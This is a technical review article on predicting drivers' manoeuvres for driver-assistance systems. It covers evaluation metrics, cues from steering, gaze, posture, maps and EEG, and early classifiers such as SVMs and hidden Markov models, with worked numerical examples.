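# Predicting what a driver is about to do: learned sequence models for driver assistance and their safety value

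## The prediction task and how success is measured

Driver intent prediction means estimating what a driver will do in the next few seconds. A computer in the car uses readings from cameras, vehicle sensors and often a map to calculate how likely the driver is to brake, accelerate, change lane or turn. The main purpose is safety. Most warning equipment reacts to what the car is already doing, and a few seconds' notice might let it respond before the driver acts.

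A driver on a motorway glances at the left mirror and, three seconds later, begins to move left without signalling. Another car is already in that lane, level with the driver's rear door, in the mirror's blind spot.

The usual equipment for this situation is a blind spot warning, which uses a sensor reading that a vehicle is alongside and the position of the turn signal lever. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) lists what such a system must do to earn credit in the US road safety regulator's consumer ratings. When a vehicle is alongside and the signal is off, a light must come on in the side mirror or the windscreen pillar. When the signal is on, the system must add a second kind of alert, such as a sound, or step up the light, for instance from steady to flashing. (NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) later moved the start of these tests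 to model year 2027.) At the moment of the glance, the mirror light is on, as it is whenever a car is alongside, but the stronger alert is off because the lever has not moved.

Turn signals are poor evidence of what a driver intends to do. Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, examined 1,791 lane changes by 103 drivers on highways around Gothenburg. The drivers signalled before starting the lane change in 60% of cases, only after starting it in 33%, and not at all in 7%. Eleven professional drivers made nearly 40% of the lane changes, so these percentages may not hold for the general public. Drivers also seem to signal less often when a signal would help most. In an NHTSA report on 135 lane-change crashes and near-crashes, 85% of drivers signalled a planned move to the left, but only 24% signalled an unplanned one.

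A predictor of intent would add an estimate of the probability that this driver will move left within the next few seconds. If that probability is high while a car is alongside, the system can give its stronger alert during the three seconds before the move. Some of the hardware is already in production cars, used for a different purpose. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of the European consumer safety ratings, rewards cars that track the driver's head and eyes. It classes a three- to four-second look at a mirror as a long distraction and awards points to cars that respond by making their collision and lane assistance more sensitive. This assesses the driver's attention without estimating which way the car will go next.

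### Manoeuvres, intent and lead time

An advanced driver assistance system (ADAS) is equipment that warns a driver, or briefly helps with steering or braking, while the human still drives. Cleij (2021) notes in *Advanced driver assistance systems*, a review for the European Commission, that there is no single definition of the term. The review leaves out systems that monitor only the driver.

In this literature, driver intent is the manoeuvre a driver is about to make, and a manoeuvre is an action that someone can mark in a recording. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (Karuppasamy, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) uses seven labels: go straight, turn left, turn right, change lane left, change lane right, slow or stop, and make a U-turn. No sensor measures intent directly, so researchers infer it from signals and check the inference against what the driver did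 next.

This check counts a predicted lane change as false if the driver meant to change lane but saw another car and gave up, because the recording shows only straight driving. The system may still have judged the driver's intention correctly.

Anticipation means predicting a manoeuvre from signals that come before it starts, while recognition means identifying one that is under way or complete. Recognition is easier because the car's own sideways movement shows what it is doing, and some tests called prediction are closer to recognition. In one such test, from the *PREVENTION* collection of road recordings, clips may run until just before the centre of the car's rear reaches the lane marking. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, notes that the lane change is nearly half complete by then and classes the task as late-stage recognition. With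 a car in the next lane, a warning at that point would come at about the moment of contact.

Lead time is the interval between a correct prediction and the start of the manoeuvre, so it depends on how researchers define the start. Jokhio and colleagues defined it as the point where the car's sideways speed reaches 0.15 metres per second, or where the car comes within 5 centimetres of the lane marking. When they tried speed thresholds of 0.20 to 0.30 metres per second, the video showed cars that had already crossed the line. Marking the start this late gives a longer lead time for the same prediction.

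### The task in symbols

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) states the task clearly. Its definition was written for surrounding vehicles recorded by a drone, but it also applies to the driver of the equipped car if the signals include data from inside the cabin.

Divide the drive into short time steps. Let O_t stand for everything the sensors report at step t, such as speed, steering angle, head position and the distance to nearby vehicles. Choose a horizon h, the stretch of future that the prediction has to cover. The unknown intent I_t is then L if a left lane change occurs between t and t + h, R if a right lane change occurs, and K (keep) if neither does. The system has to output

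P(I_t = L | O_1, …, O_t)

and the matching probabilities for R and K, with the three adding up to 1. The vertical bar means "given". Only signals up to time t stand to the right of it, and this is what makes the task anticipation. Other manoeuvres enter as further values of I_t. Jain, Koppula and colleagues (2016), in *Brain4Cars*, an influential study with cameras inside and outside the car, use five: two lane changes, two turns and driving straight.

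The correct output depends on the horizon h. Three seconds before the lane change in the example above, it is "left" for a horizon of four seconds and "keep" for a horizon of two. Kılınç and colleagues test horizons from one to six seconds, and scores at different horizons measure performance on different problems.

Jain and colleagues' system recalculates the five probabilities every 0.8 seconds and predicts a manoeuvre when its probability is the highest and passes a set threshold. It keeps that prediction for five seconds, or until a manoeuvre occurs. Using a threshold makes sense only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when the system gives a lane change a probability of 0.7, one follows about 70% of the time. Kılınç and colleagues stress that a model can distinguish lane changes from lane keeping quite well and still be overconfident.

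### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a test set has 1,000 clips. A lane change follows 100 of them, and the driver stays in lane in the other 900. The invented counts below show one system at two threshold settings.

| Outcome | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change predicted, and one follows | 80 | 40 |
| Nothing predicted, but a lane change follows | 20 | 60 |
| Lane change predicted, but none follows | 45 | 5 |
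| Nothing predicted, and none follows | 855 | 895 |

Precision is the share of predicted manoeuvres that were right. At the low threshold the system predicts 125 lane changes and 80 of them happen, so precision is 64%. Recall is the share of actual manoeuvres that the system predicted, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of uneventful moments in which the system wrongly predicts a manoeuvre, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 71%. The harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers, so F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high.

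Raising the threshold lifts precision to 89% and cuts the false positive rate to 0.6%, but recall falls to 40% and F1 to 55%. Accuracy, the share of all clips that the system gets right, is 93.5% at both settings. A system that never predicted anything would still reach 90%, so researchers in this field seldom rely on accuracy alone.

When a system must distinguish between several manoeuvres, it can also predict the wrong one. If it predicts a left turn and the driver turns right, Jain and colleagues count the error against both precision and recall, because the system made a wrong prediction and failed to predict the real manoeuvre. They average lead time over correct predictions only, so a system can have a long average lead time and still miss many manoeuvres.

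One of their baselines did well on one measure and badly on another. It was a hidden Markov model (a statistical model that steps through unobserved states) that used only the driver's face. Of the ten methods they compared, it had the lowest rate of false predictions during straight driving, at 11.5%. Its recall was only 36.8%, because it mostly gave driving straight a high probability whatever the driver was about to do. Another hidden Markov model, which used only the view outside, the car's speed and the map, had a recall of 60.2% and a false prediction rate of 63.8%. Precision was about 64% for both models, so precision alone would not show the difference between them.

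Precision also depends on how common manoeuvres are in the test data. At the low threshold, recall is 80% and the false positive rate is 5%. If the 100 lane changes fall among 9,900 uneventful moments instead of 900, the same system still makes 80 correct predictions, but its false predictions rise to 495 and its precision drops from 64% to 14%. Test sets tend to be rich in manoeuvres. For example, 405 of the 700 events that Jain and colleagues marked are lane changes or turns, a far higher share than a random sample of moments on the road would contain. Recall and the false positive rate change less between test set and road, although converting a false positive rate into false alarms per hour takes a further calculation.

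### The warning dilemma

An early warning gives the driver time to look again and stay in lane, but it is based on weaker evidence. Three seconds before the maneuver, the system may have little more than a glance and a small change of speed to work with, and drivers glance sideways for many reasons. Jain and colleagues trace most of their false predictions to drivers who were talking with passengers or looking at the scenery.

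Prediction scores also show the trade-off between warning early and being sure. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) reports tests of lane-change prediction at 3, 2, 1 and 0 seconds before the manoeuvre starts, each using its own three-second window of data. Every method's F1 score improved as the start approached. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025) suggests a shorter maximum prediction time where efficiency matters most, because fewer vehicles would then be wrongly flagged as about to change lane. Both papers concern surrounding vehicles, whose drivers a camera cannot watch closely. A view of the assisted driver's head may provide evidence sooner, but it does not remove the trade-off.

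Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive alarm with a low false alarm rate will sound mostly when no collision is coming. Predicting intent does not solve this problem. The driver in the example needs a warning only if the driver is about to move left, the lane is occupied, and the driver has not noticed the other car. A perfect predictor of intent would establish the first condition but not the third, so a driver who has seen the other car and plans to pull out behind it would still hear the alert.

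How much harm a needless alert does depends on whether the driver can make sense of it. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, put 64 people in a driving simulator with a rear-end collision warning. For one group every alarm was accurate, for two others only 29% were, and a fourth group had no warning. One of the inaccurate systems gave its needless alarms at random, and the other gave them in situations that a designer might reasonably think hazardous, such as a vehicle parking ahead. Random alarms reduced drivers' trust and their willingness to respond, while the understandable ones supported both during later events. The alarms were much more frequent than on real roads, where an earlier field test recorded about one per 100 miles, so the experiment doesn't show how many needless alerts drivers would tolerate over a year. It does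 suggest that an alert about a real car the driver has just glanced towards would do less harm than one with no visible cause.

Predicting intent could also reduce unnecessary warnings. *Driving Maneuver Prediction Based on Driver Behavior Observation* proposes adapting warnings to the driver's plans, so that a driver who is going to stay in lane gets no alert about a car alongside. But the lower the recall, the more necessary warnings are lost too. At a recall of 80%, a system that warns only when it predicts a lane change gives no warning in one lane change out of five, and some of those will be into an occupied lane.

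### Three claims that need separate evidence

The safety argument for intent prediction joins three claims, and support for one of them is not support for the others.

The claim that manoeuvres are predictable can be tested on recorded driving with the measures above. Human judgement offers a rough check that the information needed to predict them exists. In the simulator study reported in *Driving Maneuver Prediction Based on Driver Behavior Observation*, four trained observers watched video of 24 drivers and predicted turns, lane changes and braking for a pedestrian in 97% of cases. Agreement between observers ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so some of the cues were much less clear than the 97% figure suggests.

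To test whether drivers respond well to warnings based on the prediction, researchers need a trial in which people drive with the system, in a simulator or on the road. They compare these drivers' glances, steering and braking with those of people who drive without it. Recordings cannot be used for this test because the drivers in them received no warnings. A system that predicts with excellent precision could still fail, for instance if the alert startles drivers or arrives after they have already checked the lane.

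One measure of success is whether the system reduces crashes. Cleij describes the usual method, which uses police and insurance records to compare how often a given type of crash happens to cars with and without the equipment. The comparison needs large numbers of equipped cars, and it measures only the effect of the system those cars have. For example, a fall in lane-change crashes among cars with an ordinary blind spot warning is evidence that a warning based on a mirror light and the turn signal lever works, but it doesn't show what predicting the driver's intent would add.

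## What cameras and vehicle sensors show before a manoeuvre

A lane change usually shows in the driver's behaviour some seconds before it shows in the car's path. Schmidt, Beggiato and colleagues, in *Prediction of lane changes with a mathematical model using steering wheel angle*, measured this sequence in a driving simulator with a fixed cabin. Fifty-one people drove the same motorway track, with a secondary task to do, and made 3,111 lane changes. They stopped the task about seven seconds before crossing into the next lane, which the researchers interpret as a first planning phase. They started moving towards the lane marking only after that, with the steering wheel turned by 2.5 degrees on average.

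The seven seconds end at the moment of crossing, so there is less warning than that before the car starts to move sideways. The cue is also hard to use. A car can register when the driver stops tapping its touchscreen, but it has no such record of phone use or eating, and many drivers have no second task to stop. The researchers instead based their mathematical model on the steering wheel angle, which the car measures directly.

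### Steering, pedals and speed

The CAN bus, the car's internal data network, carries steering angle, pedal pressure and speed. Steering angle helps predict lane changes and turns, and drivers often release the accelerator before braking. As Jain and colleagues note, speed helps to tell manoeuvres apart because turns usually happen at lower speeds than lane changes.

Vehicle dynamics give short notice of a manoeuvre. In *Looking Inside Out*, Kung, Zhang and colleagues (2023) left vehicle data out of their predictor because an earlier study had found that vehicle dynamics correlated significantly with manoeuvres only 0.55 seconds ahead.

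How much notice vehicle data gives of a lane change depends on how a study defines the start of the manoeuvre. Suppose a driver begins a gentle lane change with a sideways acceleration of 0.3 metres per second squared. Jokhio and colleagues count the lane change as starting when the car's sideways speed reaches 0.15 metres per second, which takes 0.15 ÷ 0.3 = 0.5 seconds. If the lane change instead starts when the wheels touch the lane marking, and they began 0.9 metres from it, the notice is √(2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 2.4 seconds. This difference may partly explain why one study calls steering a promising early predictor and another finds vehicle data useful only at the last moment. By either definition, vehicle data gives no notice until the driver acts on the controls. A driver who has checked the mirror, decided to move and is waiting for a gap produces the same CAN readings as one who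 plans to stay in lane.

Ordinary driving also produces movements that look like the start of a manoeuvre. Cars drift within their lanes, and a small steering correction on or just after a curve can look like preparation for a lane change. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), which concerns surrounding vehicles, therefore adds measures of hesitation, such as a sideways speed that changes direction or a drift followed by a return to the lane centre. These measures help separate real lane changes from abandoned ones and from normal wandering, but the system cannot use them until the car drifts back.

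### Head and eyes

A dashboard camera can track the driver's head and, with more difficulty, the eyes. Drivers typically check the traffic beside them before changing lanes and look along the crossing road at an intersection, so the camera is most useful for predicting lane changes and turns.

Martin, Vora and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Driver's Gaze*, studied these glances on real freeways. They sorted gaze into nine classes, such as the left side, the rear-view mirror and eyes closed, and measured time from the moment a tyre touched the lane marking. Glances in the five seconds before that moment followed recurring patterns. Before moving right, for example, drivers spent significant time looking at the rear-view mirror and to the right. But the glances began and ended at different times from one lane change to the next. Jain and colleagues found the same variation and attributed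 it to factors such as speed and traffic. Martin and colleagues then modelled how long and how often drivers looked at each zone. The model could predict manoeuvres only a few hundred milliseconds ahead, although the first relevant glance may come five seconds before.

Head pose alone misses some of these checks because a driver can look at a mirror by moving only the eyes, as *Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) points out. Martin and colleagues list two earlier studies that sorted gaze into six zones. Adding eye cues to head pose raised accuracy from 80% to 95% in one and from 89% to 95% in the other. Gaze also helps predict the manoeuvre itself. Karuppasamy and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.1% to 74.6% by giving their video model image regions cropped around the driver's gaze. The smallest crop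 they tried brought no gain, so the area around the gaze point seems to matter too.

Eye trackers tend to fail during the head movements that matter most. Shabani and Farhani (2026), in *Context-Aware Causal Gaze Forecasting for Human–Vehicle Interaction During In-Cabin Tracking Dropouts*, recorded ten drivers for 10.5 hours with one tracker on the windscreen and another worn as glasses. The windscreen tracker lost the driver's head for 8.5% of the time, often during shoulder checks and mirror glances. Their model estimates the missing gaze from the preceding two seconds and the view of the road, with a typical error of 10.5 degrees, or about 19 centimetres on a mirror one metre away. This figure is optimistic because the road view came from a camera on the glasses, which turned with the driver's head. When the model had to use the last image from before the dropout instead, the error rose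 to 12.9 degrees.

Even perfect tracking of a driver's glances would not show why the driver looked. A glance at the left mirror may come before a lane change or be a routine check, and a glance to the side may be directed at a passenger.

Two recent models are designed to narrow this down by identifying the object the driver is looking at. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.3% accuracy in a laboratory, where people looked at highlighted objects on a screen. On recordings from real roads, after calibration on 30% of the frames from each drive, accuracy was 85.6% for the road surface, 79.9% for objects such as cars and pedestrians (nearly all of them cars), and about 47% for traffic lights and signs.

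Dense traffic makes the task even harder. Sharma, Pande and Chakraborty (2026), in *TransGaze-Object*, recorded 35 professional drivers in the Indian city of Kanpur. Their model correctly identified the object a driver was looking at, or the background, in 60% of cases, compared with 51% for the usual method of estimating a gaze point and picking the nearest object. Neither team tested whether knowing the object helps predict manoeuvres.

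### Hands, feet and posture

Hands and feet move before the controls do, so a camera on them can give slightly earlier notice than the CAN bus. *On surveillance for safety critical events* (Ohn-Bar, Tawari and colleagues, 2015) uses several cameras in the car to predict overtaking and braking. *Driving Maneuver Prediction Based on Driver Behavior Observation* (Diederichs and Pöhler, 2014), in which human observers predicted manoeuvres from video, describes the cues in the most detail.

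Researchers recruited 40 people for a simulator drive, but simulator sickness reduced the sample to 24. One camera recorded each driver's face, a second on the ceiling recorded the body and hands, and a third recorded the feet. The drive included three situations: a left turn, a lane change to the left, and a pedestrian walking close to the road, for whom drivers might brake. Each turn and lane change had a matching scene in which drivers were not told to make the manoeuvre. The researchers used 67 of the videos to list 29 behaviours, including moving a hand to the indicator, tightening the grip and lifting a foot off the accelerator.

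Four students then trained for five days and coded 27 videos each in half-second steps. They knew which manoeuvre was possible in each video and had to decide only whether it was coming, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The paper reports a 97% success rate, but also seven wrong answers out of 108, which is a success rate of 94%. Only 72 answers were right at the first attempt; for the other correct answers, the observer started with the wrong one and changed it as the video went on. The paper gives no average lead time, but notes that some decisive behaviours came only very shortly before the manoeuvre or the use of the indicator.

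All four observers found turns and lane changes easy to detect and braking for the pedestrian hard to foresee. Gaze did not differ between drivers who braked and drivers who did not, though a badly placed face camera may explain that. The drivers' feet gave the clearest evidence, although some drivers held a foot over the brake pedal and others only eased off the accelerator. Some drivers shifted their hands before a turn, while others kept them in a suitable position all the time.

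In *DriveMotion*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave a computer a similar task, using everyday driving. Their dataset records 393 hours of movement from 360 drivers as skeletons of up to 133 points on the face, body and hands, sampled ten times a second. Arm movement around the start of a manoeuvre was 3.4 times as large as in steady driving on the same routes. However, the interval they used for forecasting runs from two seconds before the start to two seconds after it, so some of this movement is probably the driver turning the wheel.

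A separate test of intent avoids that problem. A simple classifier used features computed from eight seconds of body pose to predict whether a given manoeuvre would begin within the next two seconds. The researchers used CAN data to mark when manoeuvres began but did not give them to the classifier. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing gives a score equal to the manoeuvre's share of the test windows.

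| Manoeuvre | Share of test windows | Score | Score relative to chance | Clearly above chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 0.7% | 1.9% | 2.9 times | Yes |
| Left turn | 1.1% | 3.0% | 2.8 times | Yes |
| Slowing down | 1.5% | 2.8% | 1.9 times | Yes |
| Right turn | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.8 times | Yes |
| Accelerating | 3.2% | 5.0% | 1.5 times | Yes |
| Right lane change | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.8 times | No |
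| Left lane change | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.4 times | No |

The model failed the test for lane changes in both directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that predicting them requires information beyond the skeleton, such as gaze, the road scene or the state of the vehicle. The failure may also reflect how rare lane changes were. Only about 40 of the 10,000 test windows came before a lane change in either direction, and the ratio for right lane changes equals the one for right turns, which passed. Even for the manoeuvres that passed, average precision was only 2% to 5%, so a warning based on posture alone would nearly always be false.

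### The road ahead and the map

A camera facing the road records lanes, vehicles and junctions, which show what the driver could do next and sometimes why. For example, a slow lorry ahead may be visible long before the driver decides to overtake it. Jain and colleagues point out that a driver in the leftmost lane, away from an intersection, can safely only keep straight or move right.

Kung and colleagues measured how much this context adds, using the 634 publicly available clips from Jain and colleagues' recordings. A recurrent network that received only head pose and gaze chose correctly among five manoeuvres in 66.2% of cases. When it also received the positions of nearby objects, the car's lane, the number of lanes and the presence of an intersection, it reached 87.2%. Accuracy on clips of straight driving rose from 67.3% to 87.0%, so the context also prevented many false predictions.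 The lane information came from labels supplied with the dataset, so a car that had to detect the lanes itself might gain less.

An empty lane does not mean the driver wants to use it, and a forward camera does not cover the blind spot. In one example from Kung and colleagues, a car had left the camera's view but was probably still alongside. A predictor could infer this only from the two cars' relative speed.

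GPS places the car on a map, which can show intersections and motorway exits before any camera can. At 50 kilometres per hour, a junction 100 metres ahead is about seven seconds away. The map gives early notice that a turn will be possible, but not whether the driver will take it. Unless the system knows the route, it needs evidence from the driver or the car to predict that. This is probably one reason Jain and colleagues' model that used only the outside view, speed and the map gave so many false predictions.

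### Brain signals

Some researchers look for intent before the driver moves. In *Mind2Drive*, Alosaimi, Alhamdan and colleagues (2026) recorded electroencephalography (EEG), the faint voltages that brain activity produces on the scalp, from four people driving a small electric car in Durham, England. Each wore a 16-electrode cap and drove the same 9-kilometre route eight times. The researchers trained 12 kinds of network to predict from one second of EEG whether the car would be going forward, turning left or turning right up to one second later. They did not include lane changes or braking.

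The best network had an F1 score of 0.901, averaged over the three classes. It scored 0.899 with no delay, peaked at 0.905 when predicting 0.4 seconds ahead, and fell by less than 1% at one second. The researchers link the best results, at 0.4 to 0.6 seconds ahead, to a known build-up of brain activity before voluntary movement.

The way the windows are labelled could explain such steady scores. The label is whatever the car is doing at a fixed delay after the EEG window, and the turn can begin before the window ends. A window from the middle of a long turn therefore counts as a correct prediction if the network outputs that the car will still be turning 0.4 seconds later. The network would only need to recognise a turn already under way, which would be about equally easy at every delay tested.

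The results also depended heavily on data preparation. Training on the earlier part of each recording and testing on the later part gave an average accuracy of 36.5%, little better than guessing among three options. A split that kept the three classes in balance gave 73.9%. Most versions of standard cleaning, which removes interference such as eye and muscle activity, lowered the average F1 score of four networks from 0.873 to between 0.50 and 0.58. Alosaimi and colleagues suggest that cleaning removed useful brain signals along with the noise. The networks may also have relied partly on eye and muscle movements, which a camera could record without a cap. The researchers did not test the networks on new drivers or on another route.

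## Hand-engineered features and the classifiers built on them

A cabin camera records millions of pixel values every second, but few of them help predict whether the driver is about to change lanes. Before researchers had networks that could learn from raw video, they reduced the video to hand-engineered features, which are quantities they defined in advance, such as the number of points on the driver's face that moved left. They joined the features from a fixed stretch of time into one list of numbers (a vector) and trained a classifier on vectors from drives with a known outcome.

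### Nine numbers for a head movement

Jain and colleagues used a feature of this kind, a histogram of head motion. Their software finds the driver's face, picks out distinctive points on it and follows them through the video at 25 frames a second. Four bins count the points by how far they moved horizontally since the last frame: two pixels or more to the left, less than two to the left, less than two to the right, and two or more to the right. Another four bins count the points by their direction of movement in the image, one for each quarter of the circle. A ninth number gives the mean movement of the centre of the face.

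Suppose the software is following 40 points as the head swings towards the left of the picture. Thirty points move left by two pixels or more, eight move left by less, two move slightly right, and none moves further right. Of the same 40 points, one moves up and to the right, 22 move up and to the left, 16 move down and to the left, and one moves down and to the right. If the centre of the face moves 3 pixels left, the software describes the frame as (30, 8, 2, 0, 1, 22, 16, 1, −3). It adds up 20 such lists, covering 0.8 seconds, and scales the total to a length of 1 so that the result depends little on how many points it was following.

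The histogram does not record the order of movements, so a head that swings to one side and back within 0.8 seconds fills the left and right bins about equally, whichever way it went first. It also records movement, not position, so a driver who keeps looking at the mirror produces much the same numbers as one who looks straight ahead.

Jain and colleagues described the road and the car's speed with six numbers. Three are yes-or-no facts: whether there is a lane to the left, whether there is one to the right, and whether the car is within 15 metres of an intersection, exit or similar point on the map. The others are the average, highest and lowest speed over the past five seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour a car covers 15 metres in about a second, so the 15-metre limit loses most of the early notice that a map could provide.

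### One window, one vector, one classifier

Kumar's 2012 master's thesis at the French research institute Inria, *Learning Based Approach for Online Lane Change Intention Prediction*, describes a system that uses four features: the car's distance from the left lane marking, its steering angle relative to the curve of the road, and the rate at which each is changing. At 32 frames a second, a one-second window holds 4 × 32 = 128 numbers.

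Kumar made training examples by sliding the one-second window through the four seconds around each lane change, from two seconds before the car reached the marking to two seconds after. If the window moves one frame at a time, each lane change yields 97 overlapping examples with the same label.

The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM). It treats each vector as a point in a space of 128 dimensions and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between examples of different classes. For two classes, its answer for a new vector x is the sign of

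Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

Here the xᵢ are training examples, yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of xᵢ, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. K measures how alike two windows are. Kumar used K(xᵢ, x) = exp(−g‖xᵢ − x‖²), which equals 1 when the windows are identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The output therefore depends mostly on the training examples that the new window resembles. Kumar extended the classifier to three classes (left, right and no lane change) and converted its output into probabilities.

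Kumar trained the system on 46 lane changes and 24 stretches of lane keeping, then tested it on 69 lane changes. It predicted all of them, but its precision was only 29%. At times its output switched from left to right and back within about 0.2 seconds, faster than any car could make those movements.

Kumar therefore passed the SVM's probabilities through a Bayesian filter, which combines each new reading with the probabilities from earlier ones. In the recordings, a car keeping its lane had a 0.13% chance of being in a left lane change at the next time step, and a car changing left had a 99.2% chance of still doing so. Suppose the filter starts with a 100% probability of lane keeping, and the SVM gives 80% to a left lane change, 15% to lane keeping and 5% to a right lane change. The filter multiplies 0.80 by 0.0013 and 0.15 by 0.9974, does the same for the right lane change, and rescales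 the results to add up to 1. The left lane change gets only 0.7%, so one stray reading has almost no effect. If the SVM repeats the same reading, the figure rises to 4%, then 19%, then 56%, which changes the prediction on the fourth reading.

With the filter, precision rose to 72%, recall stayed at 100%, and the average lead time fell by only 0.02 seconds. Kumar, Perrollaz and colleagues then published the same combination in a conference paper, *Learning-based approach for online lane change intention prediction* (2013).

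The lead time was only 1.27 seconds before the car reached the marking. In the gentle lane change from the previous section, the car has by then been moving sideways for about a second. Half of the training window also falls after the car has reached the marking, so this system is closer to early recognition than to anticipation. Its precision also depended on which driver it was trained on. Training on one driver and testing on another gave 78%, but swapping the two gave 55%.

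### Adding the driver's head

Kumar's four features include nothing about the driver. McCall, Wipf and colleagues had already measured the effect of this omission in *Lane Change Intent Analysis Using Robust Operators and Sparse Bayesian Learning* (2005). They argued that many earlier systems forecast the car's path and treated the forecast as the driver's intent. An inattentive driver's drift towards the lane marking then looks like a lane change, although a drifting driver needs a quite different warning.

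Their vector combined one second of data from 14 signals: seven from the car, such as steering angle and pedal positions, five on the lane and the road, and two on head movement. They used sparse Bayesian learning to handle so many numbers. This method computes a weighted sum of functions of the vector and converts the sum into a probability. It initially assumes that most of the weights are zero and moves a weight away from zero only if the data support doing so, so training discards most of the candidate functions.

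Three drivers recorded the data on strongly curved highways, where cars wander more within their lanes. McCall and colleagues used one recording with no attempted lane changes and another with many. They measured false alarms only on the first, so a lane change a driver planned and then abandoned could not count as a false alarm. The table gives results at the threshold where the share of lane changes missed equals the false alarm rate.

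| Time before the lane change | Head movement used | Lane changes detected | False alarms, as a share of lane-keeping samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | Yes | 95% | 5% |
| 2.5 seconds | No | 86% | 14% |
| 3.0 seconds | Yes | 86% | 14% |
| 3.0 seconds | No | 77% | 23% |

Head movement gave the same performance half a second earlier. That is a useful gain for a driver, but the times are measured back from the moment the centre of the car crosses the lane boundary, so some of these cars were probably already moving sideways when the prediction was made. Even the best false alarm rate, 5%, means three minutes of false alarms in every hour of lane keeping.

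The same research group at the University of California, San Diego, later built a system that ran in real time on the road. In *Lane change intent prediction for driver assistance*, Morris, Doshi and Trivedi (2011) stress that prediction was much harder outside the laboratory. According to Kumar, their vector had about 500 numbers, from radars on the front and sides of the car, a lane camera and a head-tracking camera. The classifier was a relevance vector machine, a form of sparse Bayesian learning that, like an SVM, compares new vectors with training examples. It detected 80% of lane changes, some of them three seconds ahead, but gave many false positives. The team reduced these by treating a run of detections as one intention, which lowers the number of alerts a driver would receive but does not remove isolated false detections.

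In their comparison of methods, Jain and colleagues list an SVM under Morris's name, but they trained it on their own features, so its low score doesn't show how well the San Diego system worked.

All these systems share a weakness in handling timing, because each position in the vector stands for one moment in the window. A left glance three seconds before a lane change fills different positions from one a second and a half before, so an SVM's similarity measure can score the two windows as unlike even if the glances are identical. The training data must therefore include examples of every timing. Jain and colleagues also object that researchers had trained classifiers on the whole run-up to a manoeuvre, while a system on the road has to predict the manoeuvre from only part of it.

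### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model handles variable timing better. It describes a manoeuvre as a series of states that no sensor can observe, each of which makes certain sensor readings likely. For a left lane change, these might be ordinary driving, checking the mirror and looking ahead again, although in practice the model learns the states during training and nobody names them. At each time step, the model assigns a probability to staying in the current state and to moving to each of the others. The same model can therefore fit a driver who checks the mirror for one time step and a driver who checks it for four.

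Researchers usually train a separate model for each manoeuvre. Given the readings z₁ to z_T, the likelihood under the model for manoeuvre M is

P(z₁, …, z_T | M) = Σ ∏ P(hₜ | hₜ₋₁) P(zₜ | hₜ)

where hₜ is the hidden state at step t, the product runs over the time steps, and the sum runs over every possible sequence of states. The system compares the models and favours the manoeuvre whose model explains the last few seconds best.

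In *Modeling and Prediction of Human Behavior*, Pentland and Liu (1999) applied a related idea to drivers in a simulator. They modeled each phase of an action with its own equations of motion and linked the phases with a Markov chain (a table of probabilities for moving from phase to phase). They reported 95% accuracy in predicting what drivers would do next from their first preparatory movements. A press claim puts these predictions 12 seconds ahead, but the paper's abstract, which also gives the 95% figure, describes prediction over "a few seconds". The preparatory movements are also part of the action, so the driver has already begun it when the prediction is made.

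Other early results need similarly careful interpretation. Kuge, Yamamura and colleagues (2000), in *A Driver Behavior Recognition Method Based on a Driver Model Framework*, built hidden Markov models of steering in normal lane changes, emergency lane changes and lane keeping, again in a simulator. The models could recognise the three types, which is easier than predicting them. Oliver and Pentland used the method in a real car in 2000 and predicted manoeuvres about one second ahead on average. As McCall and colleagues point out, Oliver and Pentland tested only short clips in which a manoeuvre was certain to occur, so their results include no false alarm rate.

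Salvucci's model tracing, also from these years, uses a computer model of how people drive, based on a theory of human cognition. The program simulates several drivers with different intentions, such as staying in lane or moving left, and compares their behaviour with the real driver's. It then predicts that the real driver has the same intention as the closest match. Researchers design even the link between intention and action by hand, so the method can only be as good as their theory of driving.

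### Letting the road influence the driver

A basic hidden Markov model treats a lane to the left and a glance to the left as the same sort of evidence, as if the driver's state of mind produced both. In an input-output hidden Markov model, events outside the car instead influence the hidden state, and the hidden state produces the driver's movements. Jain and colleagues write the probability of moving from state i to state j as

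P(hₜ = j | hₜ₋₁ = i, xₜ) = exp(wᵢⱼ · xₜ) ÷ Σₗ exp(wᵢₗ · xₜ)

where xₜ holds the six road and speed features and training sets the weights w. As an invented example, take two states, "settled" and "preparing to move left", and give staying settled a score of 0. If the score for starting to prepare is −3 when there is no lane on the left, the probability is e⁻³ ÷ (1 + e⁻³), or about 5%. If a free lane adds 2 to the score, the probability rises to about 27%.

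Head movements are also smooth, so the head's position at one moment helps predict its position at the next. Jain and colleagues' autoregressive version, the AIO-HMM, lets the expected head-motion features depend on the previous ones as well as on the hidden state and the road. On their recordings, its precision was about 10 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary hidden Markov model with the same features.

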